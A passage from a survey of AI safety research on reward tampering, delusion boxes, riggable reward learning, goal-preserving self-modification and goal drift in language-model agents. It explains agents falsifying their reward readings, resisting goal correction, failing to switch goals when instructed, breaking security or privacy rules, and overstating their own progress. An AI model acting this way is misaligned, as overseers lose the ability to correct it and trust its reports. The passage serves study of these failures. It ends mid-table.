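The designer needs prior weights that agree with B, but does not have to list the actions that tamper with the sensor or find the part of the agent's internal state that represents the sensor. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating the weights from a few states in which the sensor is certain to be accurate. In the chess example, the lost position is enough. If the agent expects a reward of −1 there with probability 2/3, u₁ must have a weight of 2/3. The neutral position would not help, because both candidates predict a reward of 0 there.

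They tested the method in a toy world with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings. Rewards ranged from −3 to 3, and the sensor could be accurate, reverse the reward's sign, always read −3 or always read 3. A reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor read 3. The constrained agent calculated its prior weights accurately from two states with accurate sensors, and under most experimental settings the constraint permitted only accurate sensors. The agents could go directly to any state and had only ten candidate utility functions to consider, so the experiment mainly confirms the algebra.

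Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that B and C agree exactly when the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how much disagreement the method can tolerate. The method also has difficulty with a candidate that values whatever the sensor reports, because no reading can count against it. Such a candidate may start with too little weight to matter, but they do not prove this.

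The constraint also permits some delusions. In the neutral position, where the only possible reward is 0, the agent may fix its sensor at 0 or swap the readings 1 and −1, because neither changes the reading. Everitt and Hutter write that both delusions are also acceptable in the lost position, but with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 their condition excludes them there. For example, the swap would give a reward of 1 a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3.

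If the two weights were equal, the swap would satisfy the condition even in the lost position, because the agent would expect 1 and −1 equally often whether or not it made the swap. After the swap, the agent would receive the judge's −1 as 1 and conclude that its designer wanted it to lose. In the one-step model, the agent has no incentive to make the swap, but nothing prevents it.

### Reversing the goal without changing the average

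In a longer interaction, an agent may have a good reason to reverse its goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a chess-playing agent. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays, and it receives a reward if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can invert the rule so that it receives a reward when its opponent wins.

With or without the inversion, there is an even chance that the reward will go to a white win, so the agent's expected goal is the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win 60% of honest games, its expected reward is 0.6 if it plays honestly and nearly 1 if it inverts the rule.

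Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the goal it expects to learn. The coin-flip process is not riggable, but the agent can still manipulate it. They therefore define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all possible worlds μ

where R is a candidate reward function. Each world has its own fixed probabilities for the candidates, and the history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable.

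Their main example is a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is the goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the reward by one point under either goal, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Yet if the goal were already fixed, as either banking or medicine, asking the father would score one point more.

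The researchers also built a version of this example in a 4 × 3 grid, where each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The agent can walk to a parent and ask, or go straight to the money or the stethoscope. A standard agent adopts the first answer it hears, and gives both goals equal weight if it asks nobody. A second agent pursues the goal the mother would have given if asked. The researchers treat that goal as the correct one for both agents.

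| What the agent expects the parents to say | What the standard agent does | Its score on the correct goal | Score of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
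| The same answer from both, but either is possible | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent already knows the answer but avoids asking. Until it asks, half the weight is on banking, so it calculates that taking the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked, it could earn at most 1. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under broad conditions, but the grid agent shows that this cannot be true of every way of learning values.

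The second agent is an example of a general remedy, which is to define the goal by what would have happened under some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write the reward itself. If its goal is instead the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing.

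This remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. Even in the career example, someone has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms a machine can apply to the real world.

An uninfluenceable process may also have a very odd goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent that leads to the same behaviour. Suppose each parent independently has an equal chance of saying "banker" or "doctor". In the equivalent process, the goal when both would say "banker" is 3/2 of the banker reward minus 1/2 of the doctor reward. When they would disagree, it is half of each. If the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their goals average to the banker reward. The agent behaves as before, so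 a process can meet the formal definition of uninfluenceable without having the goal its designers intended.

### When the reward channel is wrong

An agent can learn the wrong goal without manipulating anything if some of its evidence is false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a true reward and an observed one. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The paper's definition of corruption also covers badly specified rewards. For instance, a boat-racing program scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

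If any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. For every world there is a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, while the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot distinguish these worlds, so it acts the same way in both. If it earns a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one, it earns 10 in the other. The house robot, for example, cannot tell whether the reward for showering is false, or the reward for baking cakes is false and showering is good.

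An agent may still do badly when corruption is strictly limited. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence of the true one. If it cannot find out which states are corrupt, it ends up in the state whose observed reward looks best, which may itself be corrupt. With 100 states, two of them corrupt, it can lose up to 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step. An ordinary reward maximiser does no better in the worst case.

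The house robot goes wrong because it learns about the reward for showering only while it is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if the agent can also learn about a state from somewhere else, for example by asking a person in the kitchen. Suppose the robot gets information about the shower in the kitchen, the hall and the shower itself, and at most one of the three is corrupt. In the kitchen and the hall it is told that showering is worth 0, but in the shower it reads a reward of 1. If the true reward were 1, both the kitchen and the hall would have to be corrupt, so the true reward must be 0.

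More generally, suppose at most q places are corrupt and the agent can get from any place to any other. It can learn the true reward of a place if it can observe that reward from a place the designers have made safe, or from more than 2q places. If up to five places are corrupt, eleven are enough, because at least six will show the correct reward.

Everitt and colleagues think two sources of feedback could realistically meet this condition. One is stories, which can describe almost any situation and which the agent can hear in many places. The other is careful evaluation by people, who can assess any situation once the agent is back in a safe laboratory.

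Watching what a person does is less reliable, because their actions mainly provide information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which an agent that learns this way gets all its evidence from one corrupt state. The agent misreads the person's actions there, concludes that the person prefers that state, and stays in it. Researchers had disagreed about whether such agents were safe, and the example counters the argument some had made that these agents use their observations only as evidence and have no incentive to corrupt them.

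An agent without decoupled feedback can still reduce the damage through quantilisation, which means choosing at random among states with a high observed reward instead of always going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the average loss is at most 1 − (1 − √0.001)², or about 0.06 per step.

The researchers tried this in a small grid with a corrupt square that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good squares worth 0.9 each, a standard learning agent earned an average true reward of about 0.01 per step, while the best quantilising agent earned 0.77. With only one good square, the best quantilising agent earned 0.38, because a random choice was more likely to land on the corrupt square.

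All these results assume that the corruption in each place stays the same. A delusion box moves with the agent, so it could falsify what the robot hears in the kitchen, the hall and the shower, and a majority vote would not help. Everitt and colleagues left this case open.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which they revised in 2021, address agents that alter the channel themselves. They use causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. In a simplified version of one diagram, two paths lead from an action to a later reward:

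action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to a reward, though such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. The designers want the agent to earn rewards by changing the state of the world. But the reward function also lies on such a path, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with it.

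The researchers illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function to give 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. The agent can also step on squares that switch these values between 1 and −1. A reward maximiser does best by setting both values to 1 and collecting everything.

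Tampering with the inputs to the reward function follows a different path:

action → sensor → observation → reward

In this version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its observations, as if it had taped small pictures to its camera lens. The reward function works correctly but counts the pictures as diamonds, which is the delusion-box problem. The diagram also shows a possible restraint on the agent, since the fake diamonds hide useful information if it relies on the same camera to find its way. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could tamper with that one without losing this information, so its incentive to tamper would be stronger.

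### Taking the reward function off the path

One way to protect the reward function, apart from having the agent judge the future by its present one, is to make the intended reward function a fixed unknown that no action can change. The agent treats what the user says or does as evidence about it. It can still influence that evidence, but the path to a reward now goes through another decision:

action → evidence → later action → state of the world → reward

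The evidence affects the reward only by informing the agent's later action, so the agent's only incentive is to make the evidence more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them. This incentive can still be harmful, since an agent might forcibly interrogate the user to learn more.

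Armstrong and colleagues' remedy also takes the reward function out of the agent's control. In the grid, the agent works out what the reward function would have become if the agent had simply gone to the user and stayed there, and then maximises that function.

To protect the inputs, a designer can calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, as Hibbard proposed, or from the full history of actions and observations. For example, a history-based function could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right and then stops. Such a function always exists if some fixed plan reliably completes the task, but programming the plan directly would usually be easier.

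Each remedy requires something different from the engineer.

| Remedy | Protects | What the engineer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the intended reward function from evidence | Reward function | The probability of each piece of evidence under each possible goal, including evidence the agent has tampered with |
| Use the reward function that would have resulted from a harmless policy | Reward function | The harmless policy, and a way for the agent to learn how the user would have responded to it |
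| Calculate reward from the full history | Inputs | A function that recognises success without being fooled by tampering |
| Calculate reward from the agent's beliefs | Inputs | A function that interprets those beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal progress on the task |

The agent needs certain probabilities to learn the intended reward function, but it cannot learn them from experience because it never observes the intended reward. If the engineer gets them wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction from the user as uninformative. An agent that relies on a harmless policy can make a similar mistake by ignoring a correction the user would not have made under that policy.

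Calculating reward from beliefs also brings back de Blanc's problem, in which a goal defined in terms of the agent's model no longer fits when that model changes. A model might use (0.9, 0.1) to represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 and 10% that it is in state 2. After further training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old format would then encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed.

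Designers can combine a remedy for the reward function with one for its inputs. Everitt and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, the resulting agent has no incentive to tamper with either. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This can fail if, for example, others can read the agent's code, because the agent might then gain by changing its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

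## Changing the goal instead of the input: self-modification and value drift (2008 onwards)

An agent that can rewrite its observations may also be able to rewrite its own code, including its utility function. A chess agent could then replace its goal with one that every game satisfies, instead of falsifying its sensor. Whether it would do so depends on which goal it uses to judge the result.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

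Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it. Suppose a chess agent could turn itself into an agent that tries to lose. The new agent would count its defeats as successes, but the current agent judges the change by its goal of winning, so it has a strong reason not to make it. Hibbard, who called Omohundro's paper closely reasoned but non-mathematical, proved a version of this argument in 2012.

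In Hibbard's proof, a policy π is a rule that takes a history h and returns both the next action and the policy to use from then on. An agent that never modifies itself has a policy that always returns itself. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each later step. The agent scores every step with its present utility function u, even if the new policy π′ pursues something else. The optimal policy, π*, chooses the action and new policy that together have the highest value.

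π* already chooses the best action and successor after every history. If it replaced itself with a policy π′ that had a strictly higher value, π′ would have to do better than π* after at least one possible observation. The utility at that point is the same for both, so π′ would have to choose a better action or successor, which is impossible. Therefore π* never replaces itself.

The proof requires γ to be constant, so that the agent's earlier and later selves agree on how much each future step matters relative to the others. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent fails this condition because it always gives weight only to the moment m steps ahead. The proof also assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. This last assumption excludes offers such as the Simpleton Gambit.

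Hibbard asked whether an agent with a model-based utility function might rewrite that function and then delude itself. He proved that, under his assumptions, it would not. But the proof applies to other utility functions too, so an agent that maximises its reward reading would also keep its goal and go on using a delusion box to satisfy it.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that Omohundro's argument depends on how the agent calculates value. In the paper's model, each action combines an ordinary action, such as a chess move, with a choice of the utility function or policy the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any such change at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do. But a proof that this agent refrains from harmful changes also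 covers agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a program that plays different moves as it gains experience may still be following a single rule that turns histories into actions.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the value of an action:

Hedonistic: E[u_new(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]

Ignorant: E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]

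Realistic: E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, π_new)]

E is the average over possible next observations, and h′ is the history after one of them. The present utility function is u_now, and the action installs u_new. V is the value of what follows under either the agent's present policy, π, or the policy the action installs, π_new.

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the goal it will have by then. The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal, but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it chooses actions. The realistic agent also uses its present goal, but correctly predicts how its modified self would act.

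### A bug in the chess interface

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the board position and a reward between 0 and 1. A bug also lets it type a command that sets its own utility function to 1 for every history.

Suppose the agent has ten equally important games left and wins 60% of its games. It can send the command with a move in the first game without affecting that game. In the other nine, every move satisfies its new goal equally well, so it plays carelessly and wins only 10%. In the last column of the table, the agent can also use another bug to make the chess program report a reward of 1 for every game.

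| Agent | Value of playing honestly | Value of setting its goal to "always 1" | Value of falsifying the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command to change its goal because it expects ten perfect games. The realistic agent expects to win 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5 games if it changes its goal, so it doesn't send the command.

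The ignorant agent has no preference between keeping and changing its goal, because it expects to go on playing well either way. If the command to change its goal came with a slightly better move, the agent would send both. The same oversight could lead to physical damage. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would ignore this risk to its decision-making when choosing a route.

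All three agents would falsify the reward, including the realistic agent, which would not change its goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the realistic agent does not replace its utility function, not that it leaves the inputs to that function alone.

### Why the results hold

No step can have a utility above 1, so no plan can be worth more than

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

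A hedonistic agent reaches this maximum by setting its goal to "always 1", whatever else it does. Correctly predicting how its modified self will act does not prevent this, because the agent judges those actions by the new goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would become a survival agent that is hard to stop. It might instead become indifferent to being shut down, and they did not work out which outcome to expect.

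The ignorant agent leaves the new policy out of its calculation. Its utility function and beliefs ignore the record of its modifications, and it assumes that its present policy will choose every later action, so two plans that differ only in a modification have the same value. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proposition also holds for this agent, but only because he assumed that an agent won't change its policy unless the new one is strictly better. Without that assumption, nothing stops the ignorant agent from damaging itself.

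The proof for the realistic agent starts from an initial policy that is optimal by the agent's original utility function. Suppose the agent considered a successor policy that would act worse after even one possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so choosing this successor would have a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. The agent therefore chooses only a successor that also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's own choice.

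This result does not depend on how the agent breaks ties. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as installing faster code that chooses equally good actions. However, the proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. A real machine might install a harmful change by mistake. Everitt and colleagues proposed extending the theory to agents that have to learn what their modifications do.

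### Self-delusion and value drift compared

Value drift occurs when an agent's goals change gradually without anyone choosing the change. As with self-delusion, the agent may stop doing what its designers intended while its own measure of success remains high.

| Question | Self-delusion | Deliberate change of goal | Value drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The evidence | The goal | The goal, and sometimes the evidence as well |
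| Does the agent choose it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does its internal measure still read as success? | Yes | Yes, if the new goal is easy to satisfy | Often, if the measure changes with the goal |
| Can the agent notice from inside? | Yes, if it remembers using the box | Yes, if it remembers the old goal | Only by comparison with something that has not drifted |

Suppose a delivery robot's goal is to deliver parcels, but each software update moves 1% of the weight remaining on deliveries to saving battery power. After 100 updates, only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original weight is still on deliveries. If the robot compares each version of its goal only with the previous one, it never finds a large change. Comparing its present goal with a saved copy of the original would reveal the drift. The robot may also lose evidence about its deliveries if, as their weight falls, it stops checking whether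 parcels have arrived.

An agent that uses a delusion box can know that its observations are false and still have no reason to stop. An agent whose goal is drifting might object if it noticed the change, at least while enough of its original goal remained.

Value drift differs from self-delusion because it changes the agent's utility function, without the agent choosing the change. A self-deluding agent keeps its utility function and uses the box because doing so scores highly under that function. A realistic agent that foresaw drift would try to prevent it, because a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the present goal. It has no such reason to avoid a delusion box, since the box leaves its goal unchanged.

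The two problems therefore have different remedies. A utility function that depends on the true state can remove the incentive for self-delusion, but that function can still drift. For example, in what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis, a goal can lose its meaning when the agent adopts a new model of the world, even if it has never tampered with its sensors.

### The cost of protecting a goal

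A realistic agent protects its goal even if the goal is wrong. Suppose a designer mistakenly rewards a chess agent for capturing pieces, and the agent scores 0.8 per game. If the designer changed the goal to winning, the agent would capture fewer pieces and score only 0.3 per game by its current goal. Its total over ten games would be 5 points lower, so it has a reason to prevent the correction.

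Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts this kind of correction. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, but they expect a realistic agent to resist its designers' changes too. An ignorant agent would have no reason to resist, because it does not foresee that its behaviour would change, but this also leaves it unprotected against harmful changes.

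Protecting a goal can also stop an agent from learning. If the agent's utility function is supposed to change as it receives more evidence about what people want, a realistic agent will try to modify itself so that it no longer learns. The agent avoids this problem if it treats the intended goal as fixed but unknown.

Exploration has a similar problem. Suppose a designer makes the chess agent try random moves in one game out of 20, and it loses every such game. Its expected win rate falls from 60% to 0.95 × 60% = 57%. Unless the agent expects to learn enough to make up for this, it has a reason to remove the rule. If it does so and its beliefs about chess are wrong, it may never find out.

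### Measuring drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. It usually receives its goal in a system prompt, the text instructions that precede a conversation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents would keep to such a goal while managing a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt to instruct each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Each stock served one goal or the other, so the agent could not pursue both with the same money.

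In one test, the agents traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news and emails that favoured the other goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that environmental rules were reducing its returns. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change goals, but once agents started to drift, they received articles praising the new direction.

The researchers compared each agent's investments under this pressure with those it made without it. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a simple system prompt, the four models, all released in 2024, scored as follows.

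| Goal in the system prompt | Goal favoured by the messages | Range of drift scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profits | Minimise emissions | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimise emissions | Maximise profits | 0.25 to 0.37 |

A stronger prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder test, the agents had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then sell their high-emission stocks and minimise emissions. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers measured drift over the next ten quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never showed drift in its purchases in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a small amount of the old stock. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters, even without hostile messages. In general, the agents were worse at selling the old stocks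 than at buying the right new ones.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with equally long meaningless text. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the conversation alone did not explain it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that the agents were partly copying the pattern of their earlier responses, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

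### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except GPT-4o mini had a drift score of zero over 30 quarters. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

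Some of the remaining drift came from ambiguous instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included money already invested in stocks. Recovery also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to rank patients, most models that took over from a drifting agent recovered.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would accept a new goal. After 15 quarters of maximising profits, the researchers changed the system prompt to tell the agent to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, whereas the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. This looks like the resistance to correction that Everitt and colleagues predicted, but the agents may not have noticed the change or may have copied their earlier trades. Menon and colleagues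 warn that agents that are more resistant to drift may be harder to correct.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a system prompt and the values a model acquired in training. In one experiment, the prompt told coding agents to save time by reusing an earlier login check for payments, while comments in the code argued for checking again. GPT-5 mini followed the prompt at first, but by the ninth of 12 tasks it was violating the prompt in all ten runs. When the prompt favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model showed little drift.

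Models sometimes drifted towards the less safe option. In another experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule requiring it to remove personal information after comments argued that the full data would be more useful.

GPT-5 mini's behaviour counts as drift if its goal was the instruction in the system prompt. But if training had already given it a stronger preference for security, it may have moved away from the assigned goal without any change in that older preference, because the comments gave it more reasons to act on the preference.

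### A changed goal or changed behaviour?

Arike and colleagues measured behaviour and made no claims about the agents' internal states. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout these experiments, so in Everitt and colleagues' terms, each agent kept the same policy and acted differently only because its history had grown.

In a further test, Arike and colleagues erased the conversation after the first phase but kept the system prompt and the investments. A longer first phase then no longer led to significantly more drift. The first phase therefore influenced the model mostly through the conversation, and there was no sign of a lasting change in the model.

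The agents' descriptions of their goals often changed too. At the end of each run with a change of direction, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never described a drifted goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of the runs with hostile messages. One Claude 3.5 Haiku agent recalled both phases of its instructions in detail, then said it was now in "pure performance maximization mode". These answers are evidence that the drift was more than careless trading, but an agent could also produce them by continuing the pattern of the conversation.

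Some agents could notice the problem when prompted. After stating its goal, a GPT-4o agent reviewed its investments and recommended selling two high-emission stocks. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports a related effect in ordinary conversations, where drift settles at a stable level that reminders can lower. For example, if each exchange removed 20% of the existing drift and added 0.1, drift would settle at 0.5. A reminder that halved the amount added would lower this level to 0.25.

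Researchers also need to know what an agent believes before they can tell a changed goal from a mistaken belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that misses its destination in a grid because its map is wrong, although its moves make sense on that map. The researchers decoded such a map from the internal activity of the language model GPT-OSS-20B and compared it with the agent's moves. The trading and coding experiments did not include such a test.

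### Agents that edit their own instructions

If an agent saves changes to its own instructions or memory as it works, erasing the conversation does not undo them. *SEABench* (2026) studies such agents and uses the term "endogenous misalignment" for harmful changes that result from these updates under realistic user pressure, without an attacker. This is close to value drift, although an agent can become unsafe without acquiring a new goal.

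*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a case in which saved experience had this effect. None of the tested models behaved unsafely without a memory of earlier tasks, but some did when they had that memory. The agents could learn simple rules that had correlated with success in their records and apply them where they did harm. A particular incident in the records could be enough to trigger the behaviour, so the change was not always gradual.

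Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts in 54 runs. In a third of the runs, the model was told to create a happier version of itself, which gave it a chance to make something like a hedonistic change. GPT-5.1 repeatedly gave itself permission to have positive internal states, and its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800. But honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts and remained stable, even in a run with more than 100 revisions.

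This stability is weak evidence that the models were protecting their goals, because Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and the models' underlying training stayed the same. A model's own report of progress can also be unreliable. In the longest run, GPT-4o described its fiftieth version as a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly replaced adjectives and headings, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded".

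Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements of values to follow while improving a program over 15 rounds. On a programming-contest problem, agents told to prefer bold changes did much better than agents told to be cautious. When the agents could revise these statements in every round, the performance differences shrank to about a third of their previous size, with the bold agents doing worse than before and the cautious ones doing better.

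Most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. Omohundro's argument implies that the agents would have preserved the statements if these had been their final goals. The agents seem instead to have treated them as advice on how to do the task, and an agent can rewrite such advice without changing its goal.

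## Simulated agents, human choices and the dispute over what training instils (2017 to 2022, with later replies)

The agents in most of these arguments can predict what each action will do. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program starts with almost no information about its surroundings and learns by trial and error, so it was less clear that it would ever use a delusion box. From 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind tested this in simulated worlds.

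### Tomatoes and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of simulated worlds no larger than 10 × 10 squares. In many of them, the agent's reward differs from a hidden performance score that measures what the designers wanted. In the tomato-watering world, the agent waters a plant by walking onto its square, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered to the agent, while the performance score is the number that are watered. On one square, the agent has a bucket over its head that makes every plant look watered, although the bucket does not water any of them.

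Suppose the garden has ten plants. An agent that keeps eight of them watered on average earns 800 over a 100-step episode. An agent that takes ten steps to reach the bucket and then stays there earns at least 90 × 10 = 900. Even if every plant was watered when the agent arrived, about half would be dry after 23 more steps and 94% after 90.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C was unstable. Both programs learned to collect a high reward by altering their observations, but their performance scores were poor.

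Neither program needed to understand the bucket to learn to use it. Rainbow, for example, began by moving entirely at random, and in such a small world a random walk soon leads to the bucket. The reward then jumps, and learning makes the same move more likely next time. A universal agent, by contrast, would use the bucket because it had worked out what the bucket does.

Leike and colleagues consider the objection that the test is unfair. They ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters the whole garden, since in both cases the agent goes to a certain square and all the plants look watered. They reply that designers want agents to follow the spirit of an objective, and that an agent could do so if it had other sources of information, such as the decoupled feedback that Everitt and colleagues had proposed. *AI Safety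 Gridworlds* has remained in use, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the tomato task among its tests.

Another of the worlds shows that the learning rule matters as well as the reward. The agent can collect gold worth 50, and on the way it can drink whisky worth 5, which makes it move at random most of the time. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky, but with a different update rule, called Sarsa, it learned to walk around the flask. The usual rule values each move as if the agent will always make the best move afterwards, so it leaves out the effect of being drunk, much as Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent overlooks the effect of modifying itself. Sarsa values each move by what the agent really does afterwards, including its random moves.

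### A reward stored in two blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made the reward channel an ordinary part of the simulated world, whereas Leike and colleagues had put the bucket in the garden as a trap. The agent walks around a three-dimensional simulation collecting apples. A supervising program communicates the reward by setting the distance between two blocks, which the agent then reads. The agent can also push, carry or throw the blocks, and so change the reward it reads.

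At each step, the program places one block at the correct distance from the original position of the other, the base block. Suppose the reward is 1 and the agent pushes the first block 20 units farther away. It then reads 21, but the program puts the block back at the next step. If the agent instead carries the base block 20 units in the opposite direction, every later reading is 20 too high.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved:

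- An agent that maximised its reward reading went straight to the blocks and carried them away, ignoring the apples.
- An agent that learned to imitate a demonstrator, whose actions it also read from blocks, collected the apples and left the blocks alone.
- An agent that received a score for the long-term value of each action, and maximised only the next score, collected apples until it came close to a block. It then picked the block up.

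The imitating agent could in theory have fixed its blocks so that the demonstrator always seemed to do the same thing, which would have been easy to copy. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box in this way. It plans to make its future predictions easy, whereas the imitating agent only adjusts itself to match each demonstration it receives.

Tampering is easiest when a task brings the agent into contact with whatever provides its feedback. Kumar and colleagues compare moving inanimate objects with a task that requires talking to the supervisor. They also give the example of an AI that manages an economy and is rewarded for good statistics. It might influence how surveys are done so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment does not.

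Researchers can use the blocks to measure tampering as the difference between the value the program wrote and the value the agent read, but they can't tell from this difference whether the agent moved a block to get a higher reading or just bumped into it. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each agent with one that has no reason to tamper.

### Asking about one action while taking another

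*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used the same simulation to test a remedy. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its later consequences. At each step, the agent's policy π randomly selects an action a to carry out and, independently, an action k to ask the supervisor about. The agent learns only from the rating of k.

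Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true rating of action k in situation s. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds an amount c to the rating, and that c depends on what the agent has done but not on which action it asked about. Suppose an agent currently works half the time and tampers half the time. Working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to every rating the agent reads.

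| How the agent learns | Average reading for working | Average reading for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| From the rating of the action it takes | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
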